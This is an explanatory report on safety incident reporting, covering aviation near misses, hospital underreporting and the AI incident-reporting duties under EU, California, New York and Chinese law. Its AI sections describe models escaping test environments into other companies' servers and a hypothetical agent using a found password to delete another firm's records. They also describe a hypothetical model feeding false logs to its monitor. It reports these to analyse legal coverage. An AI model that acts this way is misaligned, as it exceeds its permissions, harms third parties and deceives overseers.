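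Using the software to rank reports for people to read is safer than letting it discard any. This works as long as the analysts eventually read every report. With ten times the intake and the same staff, they never would, and a low ranking would amount to a rejection. Managers would then at least need to have people check a sample of the low-ranked reports to find out what they were missing.

NASA received 640 public comments on its 2025 filing. One recommended using large language models to summarise reports, while another warned that automated processing would damage safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it was considering "enhanced processing techniques" if resources allowed.

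### What the records showed near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators then reviewed the safety data for the area, and NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes their findings.

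| Source | Period | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters | Total searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports (ASAP) | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 | 520 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | 172,518 reports |
| NASA's system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Public database |
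| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 944,179 airline take-offs and landings |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | The same |

The widely known count of 15,214 close encounters came from radar, according to the final report. When the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced it in March 2025, she said it came from a voluntary reporting system, FlightGlobal reported. Not all 15,214 were near misses, because pilots are allowed to keep clear of each other by sight, and radar does not record whether they were doing so. A stricter definition of "close" reduces the count to 85. Early estimates conflicted so much that the NTSB set up a group to reconcile them, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

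Even so, NASA's system contained warnings. The most recent report, from April 2024, described a helicopter about 300 feet below an airliner on approach. The crew had heard nothing about it from the controllers, and the pilot asked for better separation from helicopters flying along the river.

Too many reports may not have been the problem, since the relevant ones could be found once somebody asked about helicopters. After the crash, an automated FAA analysis used an AI model to sort through the mandatory reports and summarise the common problems. Even so, only about one in 1,900 mandatory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* had pointed out in 2010 that the FAA's plan for managing safety data did not fully address the analysis and staffing it would need.

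The FAA already had software that flagged risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 in the area around the airport, about 24 a month. The FAA's reviewers classified none of them as near collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and reviewers did not normally look for matching voluntary reports. Workload may have played some part, since the reviewers also covered other airports, but this area produced fewer than one flag a day. Better sorting would not have helped while reviewers were focused on rule violations.

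Some staff at the control tower also knew about the danger without having to find it in a database. After a near collision in the same place in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or removing the helicopter route beside the airport. Its members made more proposals in later years, and recalled that higher management never explained why nothing happened. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for places on the ground.

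Other organisations had too little information to press the point. PSA had its own pilots' reports but not the radar data. The Army took no part in the industry's data-sharing programme, and its reporting system held no reports of near misses in the area. Most helicopter operators did not know that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and when one of them found out, it changed its procedures.

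Those warnings also show how a threshold can hide real danger. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first announces "Traffic, traffic" and, if the danger grows, orders the crew to climb or descend. Its designers switched off the orders below 900 feet during descent, partly to spare pilots false alarms near airports. The jet's crew heard the announcement about 20 seconds before the collision but never got an order. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give orders down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent.

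The 900-foot limit was meant to prevent alert fatigue in the cockpit, but it also removed much of the evidence about the most dangerous stretch of the river. PSA required its pilots to report every order but not every announcement, so they did not have to report a close call below that height. Analysts in the data-sharing programme used the same orders to look for collision risk. They noticed some risk near two bridges further from the airport but could not see it closer in. Announcements might have filled the gap, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them.

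The NTSB asked the FAA to define when aircraft are too close to each other and to publish a database of these encounters. It also asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision soon afterwards, while the data still exist. This would give the evidence to airlines and helicopter operators, who can change their own procedures. But only the FAA can move a helicopter route, and its own controllers had been asking it to do that for years.

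## Why do people stop reporting, and what keeps them at it?

The controllers at Reagan airport kept proposing changes for years, although nobody told them why nothing happened. Many people would have given up sooner. Reporting fatigue is a decline in people's willingness to report because reporting takes effort or has no visible result. It is hard to detect because the number of reports also falls when people become afraid to report or when fewer things go wrong.

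### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a charter company's pilots file 100 reports one year and 70 the next. The company could look for the patterns below, though declines often have more than one cause.

| What the company could check | If fewer incidents happened | If pilots became afraid | If pilots grew tired of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that radar or auditors pick up without a report | Fall about as much as reports | No fall | No fall |
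| Which reports disappear | All kinds, or the kind the company fixed | Those that would incriminate the pilot | Minor ones, and those that take longest to write |
| When the fall began | After a fix, or a drop in flying | After the company punished someone who reported | Gradually, or after the form got longer |
| What pilots say in a survey | They saw nothing to report | They fear the consequences | It takes too long, or nothing comes of it |

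The first row gives the best evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Surveys are cheaper and can still rule out some explanations. *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* describes a survey of 94 staff, of whom 46 had filed no report in six months. Thirty-four of those 46 said they had not noticed any incident, and only one had chosen not to report. But a survey can't reveal incidents that people failed to recognise or would rather not admit seeing.

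It also helps to count the people who report. One hospital project with junior doctors, *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, counted them because a few enthusiasts were each filing several reports a month. If two such people leave, the number of reports can drop sharply even if everyone else reports as often as before.

### Charter pilots

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs an ASAP for charter and private operators, in which a three-party committee reviews reports. According to ACSF's *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025), its 292 members sent 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025, but the monthly total fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic push up reports early in the year, that safety, compliance and training might have improved, and that fewer people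 might be taking part. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation credited its members' safety measures for a decline over the year and promised to check that "Reporting Fatigue" was not a factor.

Kerry Lynch suggested in AIN's *ACSF* (2025) that lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because NASA's system was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. But most of NASA's reports come through airlines' own programmes, so they are weak evidence about charter pilots.

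The figures for 2026 are more informative. Members sent 760 reports between January and June, according to ACSF (2026), 29 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The season cannot explain that. Less flying probably doesn't either, since the foundation mentions record charter activity. (The yearly totals are no help. ACSF's *2024 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives 888 events and the 2025 overview gives 1,458, yet the foundation describes a fall, so it has apparently counted them differently.)

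The best evidence comes from reports of events that the FAA could learn of anyway, for instance because the crew declared an emergency or a controller warned the pilot of a possible violation. A pilot who has had such a warning has a strong reason to file, even if the form is tiresome. These reports fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to fewer than 30 in each of the last four quarters, a steeper drop than in reports as a whole. Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, so some of the decline probably reflects fewer events. But the numbers are small, and they would also fall if members left or controllers issued fewer warnings.

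The foundation also pointed out that altitude deviations and close encounters with other aircraft had made up 31 to 33 per cent of reports in each of the last three years, and inferred that the pattern of risk had not changed. This is weak evidence, because the proportions would also have stayed the same if pilots had become 29 per cent less willing to report incidents of every kind. The foundation concluded that its data could not yet show how much the risk had changed.

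### Air Force crews

The US Air Force's mobility crews, who fly transport and refuelling aircraft, have a similar programme. They filed 688 reports in fiscal year 2024. With one month of fiscal 2025 left, they had filed 483, and The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2025) projected a total of 543. That projection was generous, because it assumed 60 reports in the last month and the crews had been averaging 44 a month.

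The article offered three theories: crews were flying fewer hours, they did not understand the programme's value, or they had too much paperwork after a flight. But it also said "we do not know the answer". The Air Force could test the first theory by dividing reports by flying hours. A 10 per cent drop in flying hours, for example, would lower the expected number of reports to about 619, which would account for roughly half of the fall.

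The other two theories amount to fatigue, or something close to it. Yet most of the article is about just culture, and it urges commanders to assure crews that they will not suffer for honest mistakes. Such assurances help people who are afraid, but they don't reduce the paperwork. The article's other advice fits fatigue better. It tells specialists in areas such as maintenance and training that they must reply in writing to every report about hazards in their area.

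The article also describes crews who thought their flight was not "ASAP worthy" because nobody had nearly died, and others who believed only the aircraft commander could file. These crews misunderstand which reports the programme accepts, and may be neither tired nor afraid.

### Why hospital staff do not report

Hospitals have studied non-reporting far more than airlines have. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and found 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of the consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, but accounted for just over a fifth of the total. The reporting process followed with 110 mentions and the nature of the incident with 92. These counts measure how often researchers mention each barrier, which may differ from how many reports it prevents.

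People can also become less afraid of reporting without finding it any less work. *Learning in radiation oncology* surveyed staff before and after a new reporting system was introduced. Radiation therapists became less afraid of punishment, and the share of all staff who saw no barriers rose from 34 to 43 per cent. But the most common complaint was that reporting takes too long, and the share of staff who said so went from 31 per cent in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2021. Similarly, at the railroad site that disciplined some reporters, more workers put non-reporting down to the bother than to fear.

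*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, summarises focus groups in which 52 staff at a mental health trust named time as the biggest barrier to reporting. They also resented copying out information that was already in other systems. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, a staff survey, 30.3 per cent said long and complex forms put them off reporting, and 31.3 per cent said the same of getting no feedback.

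A midwife in *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, had filed many reports with recommendations and said "I don't ever recall getting any response back from that". Her colleagues complained of generic replies, such as "we are recruiting", that ignored what they had written. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a lack of feedback made the fear of punishment worse. This makes sense because a person who hears nothing can't tell whether managers have ignored the report or are using it against them.

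Many staff are also unsure what to report. In a survey of 229 nurses in Jordan, described in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, only 52.8 per cent were confident about what counts as a medication error. About half thought people should report only serious errors, which would exclude most near misses.

### How much harm goes unrecorded

Measuring what reporting misses requires finding the incidents another way. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had clinicians review the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The clinicians found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked these up, and found that they had missed half.

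Hospitals missed an estimated 49 per cent of patient harm events. The companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), states that hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events they answered questions about, or 35 per cent. The two shares do not add up to 100 per cent, possibly because hospitals could not tell whether they had captured some events. In 2012 the office put the missed share at 86 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from counting more sources, since the older report's title refers only to incident reporting systems and the newer estimate includes other kinds of surveillance.

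In many cases, staff did not think of the event as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. They were often not trying to hide it. HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events in 2012, and in 2025 it was still asking federal agencies to agree on definitions.

A legal duty to report did not ensure that hospitals reported. They had to report 15 of the 94 captured events to state or federal systems, but they reported only five. The events they did not report to states included two that contributed to a patient's death. In another case, staff mistakenly believed that an infection had begun before the patient was admitted, but it had developed more than three days after admission.

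A Swiss study from 1999 found an even larger gap. On some hospital units a clinical pharmacist joined ward rounds, read charts and questioned staff, while other units relied on doctors and nurses to report. The units with the pharmacist recorded 15.5 adverse drug events per 1,000 patient-days and the others 1.4. If the units were otherwise alike, ordinary reporting caught about 9 per cent of the events a pharmacist would have found. But the researchers did not assign units at random, and the pharmacist who looked for events also counted them.

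### What brings in more reports, and better ones

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), the best review of remedies for underreporting, found 15 studies of ways to get health workers to report more. Most of these studies counted adverse drug reactions, which often involve no mistake, so the results may not carry over to reports in which people admit an error. The table shows the review's best estimates, as multiples of the usual number of reports.

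| Remedy | All reports | Serious reactions | Unexpected reactions | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching session, reminder card and report form | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | Low |
| Questions about reactions added to the discharge form | 2.1 | Not measured | Not measured | Low |
| Redesigned web form for medication errors | 1.8 | Not measured | Not measured | Very low |
| Letters or emails | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Very low |
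| Payments, with fines or teaching | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | Very low |

Teaching has the strongest support, from five randomised trials in Portugal and Spain. On the review's illustrative figures, it raised reports from 80 to 240 a year per 1,000 practitioners. It also seems to have made the reports more useful, because reports of unexpected reactions rose more than the total. These are reactions that the drug's official product information does not mention, so regulators most need to hear about them. However, four of the five trials used the same group of Portuguese hospital areas, so they are not fully independent. In almost all the studies the effect disappeared within six months, and the review suggests that hospitals might have to repeat the sessions twice a year.

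A French trial came closest to testing one form that serves several systems. Doctors already had to complete a hospital discharge form, and reports doubled after researchers added questions to it about when a reaction occurred and how it developed. American airlines similarly save their staff effort by forwarding company reports to NASA.

The evidence for easier forms is weaker. An American hospital added standard screens and drop-down menus to its online form, and reports of medication errors rose by 80 per cent within a year. The study had no comparison hospital, so something else could have caused the rise. Two other studies, in Spain and Portugal, tested forms that were included in prescription pads or linked from patient records. Together they suggest that reports roughly doubled. The Spanish hospital also sent out a quarterly bulletin on drug reactions. The bulletin is the closest any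 of the 15 studies came to testing the effect of published lessons, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the forms.

None of the 15 studies isolated the effect of replying to reporters or of giving them protected time to report. Several successful packages of measures included replies. Vijayan and Limon (2022), in *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, combined replies with teaching, support from hospital leaders and a financial incentive, and monthly reports rose from between zero and two to an average of 10.4. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review, describes two regional Australian hospitals where reporting rose after they improved feedback, offered more ways to report and trained staff. The review found no studies of what helps health workers act on a report to prevent the incident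 from happening again.

For incident reporting in general, Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* found only four usable studies. Two showed an increase in reporting, and the reviewers drew no conclusion for practice. The case for replying to reporters therefore rests mainly on what staff say they want. Replying is still probably worthwhile, since a specific reply addresses one of their most common complaints. But personal replies take up analysts' time, which overloaded systems lack, and they conflict with some kinds of protection. Once NASA has returned a pilot's identification strip, it can't write to tell her that her report led to a chart correction. It can only publish the correction, which she may not see.

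### Does paying for reports fill a system with trivial ones?

If a hospital pays for each report, staff can earn more by reporting every mild rash. Targets have the same weakness, because a ward that is short at the end of the month may report minor cases to make up the number. Shalviri and colleagues worried that rewards and punishments could also produce false reports, but none of their 15 studies counted those.

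The limited data on payment fit this objection. A Spanish scheme paid doctors 1 per cent of their salary for reporting drug reactions and added meetings and reminder cards. A Chinese scheme paid the same and fined doctors twice as much for failing to report. The best estimates for the two schemes combined are that total reports rose 4.3-fold and serious reports doubled. On the review's illustrative figures, that means 263 extra reports to get 11 more serious ones, or about 24 extra reports for each additional serious one, compared with about 7 for teaching.

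These estimates are extremely uncertain. The true effect of payment on the total number of reports could be anything from a large fall to a 57-fold rise, so the difference between paying and teaching may be due to chance. The best estimate is still that serious reports increased, and a hospital that now receives almost no reports might accept many about mild rashes to get more of the serious ones. Some programmes also want reports of small events. The Mobility Forum told crews that an ordinary flight was worth reporting and that three or four sentences were usually enough.

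The objection applies most strongly to paying for each report, and hospitals have found other ways to use incentives. Vijayan and Limon tied payment to the solutions that junior doctors proposed for problems they had reported. Craig, Smith and Shaeffer (2024), in *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns*, describe a programme for 122 junior doctors in Iowa. It required first-year doctors to file at least one report and told everyone who filed how the hospital was dealing with the problem. Requiring only one report gets people to learn the form without rewarding them for filing more.

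## Which AI incidents must be reported today, and what protection does the law give?

The law requires companies to report very few AI incidents. As of December 2026, the EU requires reports from the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and California requires them from mostly the same companies. New York's reporting requirement starts in 2027. The EU has also passed a broader requirement for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but it probably won't apply to anyone until December 2027.

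| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days |
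| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) | Three kinds of actual harm, and one kind of deception by a model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
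| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same as California | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

Near misses fall almost entirely outside these laws, and none of the four gives a company immunity for the incident it reports.

### Europe's duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or sorting emergency calls, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts.

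Suppose a system for sorting emergency calls ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and the caller dies before an ambulance arrives. The provider must report the death to the national authority within 10 days of learning about it. The deadline is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for other serious harm. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

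Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an indirect causal link is enough to trigger a report, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The provider would probably have to report the death even if a human dispatcher had approved the ranking. The Commission took comments on the guidance and a reporting template until November 2025 and apparently has not published final versions.

Sources disagree on whether Article 73 is in force. The Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, tells firms that the reporting duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of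 technology laws, lists the duty as in force for many products since 2 August 2026.

The second reading follows the wording of the amendment, which postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, whereas Article 73 is in another chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which providers the reporting duty could bind. The central bank's dates are therefore probably right in practice.

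Some systems could remain exempt from the duty for much longer. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates falls under the amended Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it might never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many that sort emergency calls, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

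### Europe's duty for the most powerful models

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

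The article sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published a matching report template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadlines:

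- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The company then updates its report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after resolving it.

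The five-day category matters most for AI agents but has the weakest legal basis. The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the code (Meta declined in 2025) could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in causes one of the harms in the Act, such as serious damage to property.

Even when a company has signed, it can be unclear what it must report. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which first reported the story, noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

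The code collects some information about near misses, because a company that reports a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses. But the company has to report only after someone suffers serious harm or a breach occurs. A model that repeatedly tries and fails to break out of its test environment would not trigger a report by itself.

Reporting rules also have a gap for harm that builds up gradually. If a companion chatbot makes thousands of lonely users slightly more isolated over a year, there might be no single conversation serious enough to report, and the company may be unable to say what day the incident happened.

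### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
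4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The first three categories therefore apply only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds that amount.

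The fourth is the only one that can cover a near miss. Suppose a model running inside an AI company sends false activity logs to its monitoring software while copying files it was told to leave alone, and an employee notices before it does any damage. The company might have to report this, but only if it decides that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, so if it decides against reporting, the state may never learn of the episode.

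New York originally tied its reporting duty to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition but gives companies 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to LawAI, a research institute. Companies therefore don't have to apply three different tests, but any event outside the definition is not covered by any of the three laws.

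Congress has not passed a general reporting law for AI, though federal reporting rules cover some incidents, such as crashes of automated vehicles. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes two bills that followed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day. The article also warns that rules could leave the government less informed if they discourage companies from reporting voluntarily.

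### China

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. China has more general rules that can cover some of the same events. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. That duty mainly concerns what a model produces, so many failures by agents would fall outside it.

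China's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than the Western laws. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. If an operator took reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it on time, the authorities have discretion to treat it leniently, which is close to waiving the penalty. The duty to report falls on whoever runs the affected network, which may not be the company that made the AI.

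### An agent damages another company's systems

Suppose a large American developer rents out a coding agent built on its own frontier model. A customer in Germany asks the agent to tidy up some old accounts. The agent finds a forgotten password, uses it to enter a delivery company's servers, and deletes the shipping records. The company's booking site is down for two days, repairs cost €400,000, and nobody is hurt.

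Under California's law, the developer probably does not have to report anything. The developer lost control of its model, but that must be reported only if someone dies or is injured. The financial loss is also far below a billion dollars, and the agent did not deceive its developer. The answer would be the same in New York in 2027.

Article 73 would not cover this case either, even once it applies. It covers only high-risk systems, and a general coding agent is not normally one, because tidying up accounts is not a listed use.

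Article 55 probably requires a report. If the developer has signed the code, unauthorised entry followed by the deletion of records looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer has five days to report it. If it has not signed, it can argue that €400,000 of repairable damage is not "serious harm to property", and the Act sets no monetary threshold for such harm.

The delivery company may have its own reporting duties. If the deleted records included personal data, European privacy law would generally require it to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. But the company may not know which AI model entered its servers, let alone why. The developer has the agent's logs, which would be more useful to other developers than the delivery company's account of the damage.

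Small changes to the facts would change the reporting duties. If the agent had also deceived the developer's monitoring software to hide its actions, the company might have to report to California, provided that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If the victim had been a hospital and a patient had died because of the outage, California would require a report within 15 days and the European code within 10. If an engineer had cancelled the deletion in time and no serious breach had occurred, nobody would have to report it, even though the cause in every case would be an agent that would use any password it found.

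The laws also don't specify how to count incidents. If the agent did the same thing at three delivery companies in one afternoon, the developer might treat this as one incident or three. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field. The answer affects the statistics more than the duty to report, but a regulator that receives one report about three break-ins could underestimate how often break-ins happen.

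### The real case

The break-in at Hugging Face was similar to this example, but it began in an internal test. OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI announced the incident publicly and told the AI Office.

Sources disagree about whether the incident had to be reported. LawAI considers it far from clear that the state laws required a report, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) goes further, saying that they do not cover what happened. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that other lawyers question whether the EU AI Act applies to the recent incidents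 at all.

One reason for doubt is that the Act largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows a related exclusion for models developed and used solely for scientific research. If a model escapes from a test before its release, its developer can argue that the Act does not yet cover it. A regulator could reply that the test stopped being internal when the model entered another company's servers. The testing exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but its drafters were presumably thinking of tests that a company deliberately runs in those conditions.

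This dispute matters because companies often first give a new model dangerous tasks during internal tests. If the exclusion covers those tests, the European reporting duty will not apply to some of the incidents that other developers most need to know about.

### What happens to a company that reports

Under the European template, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop the AI Office from opening an investigation based on the facts in the report.

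The Act requires the authorities to keep information such as trade secrets and source code confidential. But they can share reports with each other. For example, when one company makes both a high-risk system and the model it is built on, it reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority. If the AI Office later finds a violation, it publishes its decision, including the company's name and any fine.

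The July amendment also lets the AI Office use what it collects when investigating AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This restriction is weaker than the one that protects American pilots. It should keep the information out of a tax case, for example, but the regulation's purposes include fining the company for breaking it. The restriction also may not cover incident reports, because it applies to information gathered under the article on investigations, and incident reports are submitted under a different article.

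A company that reports may at least get a smaller fine. When authorities set a fine over an AI system, the Act requires them to consider how they learned of the violation, including whether the company told them itself, and how far it cooperated. The Act does not specify how much self-reporting should reduce the fine. The separate rules on fines for general-purpose models do not list self-reporting as a factor, though they do list commitments that a company made under the code.

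The closest European equivalent to the FAA's disclosure programme for airlines is a settlement, in which a company offers commitments to fix a problem during an investigation of an AI system. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitments or gave misleading information. But a company can offer commitments whether or not it reported the problem, so the possibility of a settlement gives it little extra reason to report.

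California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a journalist cannot use a records request to get one from the Office of Emergency Services. But the state attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can use a report as evidence and share it with other state agencies or the federal government.

The exemption also does not create an evidentiary privilege. It limits what the state must release, but it does not stop someone suing the company from demanding the company's own copy. SB 53 has no equivalent, for a company's analysis of why a model failed, of the privilege that covers American hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations.

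The danger is smaller than this suggests, because SB 53 does not make it an offence to have an incident. It penalises companies that fail to report one, make false statements or break their own published safety rules. A company that followed its rules can report an accident without exposing itself to a penalty under SB 53. A company that skipped one of its own promised tests has more to fear, and the explanation of why the model failed may be exactly where the skipped test comes up. It can comply with the law by filing a short, plain statement of what happened, which leaves that part out. (Employees who report have separate protections.)

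### What silence costs

The maximum fines differ greatly for a large developer, such as one with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year, that deliberately fails to report a serious incident.

- California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation.
- New York will be able to fine it up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.
- The EU can fine it up to 3 per cent of turnover, which would be €600 million.

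California's penalty also applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but does not face that fine.

In Europe, the amendment closed a gap in the penalties for hiding an incident that involves a high-risk system. Article 73 was not on the Act's list of provisions that carry the 3 per cent fine, so penalties depended largely on national law. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the fine now covers any applicable provision, listed or not. If the company behind such a system refuses to comply with a formal demand for information, the AI Office can also charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, or up to about €2.7 million a day for the developer in the example. The AI Office has five years to impose fines, and for a continuing violation that period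 starts when the violation ends.

These fines, even one of €600 million, deter a developer only if it thinks someone might discover that it failed to report. If it puts the chance of discovery at one in ten, California's maximum fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which could easily be less than the cost of one lawsuit brought with the help of the report.

A developer that hides an incident is more likely to be caught if someone else noticed it. Another company will often notice if its servers have been broken into. But when a model deceives its developer in an internal test, there is no outside victim, and the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. The fines are therefore least effective for this kind of incident, which is the only kind of near miss that SB 53 covers.

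### Voluntary promises

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Axios reported in early September 2026 that the final version of the White House's AI framework had no process for public incident reporting. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might find incidents that a company has missed or hidden, but these deadlines do not require the company to report them to anyone.

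Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. But the call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already published accounts of their incidents that summer, including one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found these accounts insufficient and sent both companies formal questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to leave out,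 so even a prompt and apparently frank account may not answer a regulator's questions.

### How many reports so far

No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under these laws. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year, starting in 2027.

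The few known cases come from journalists and officials. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission has received at least one incident report from OpenAI. A spokesperson mentioned the report when announcing an investigation into claims that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May.

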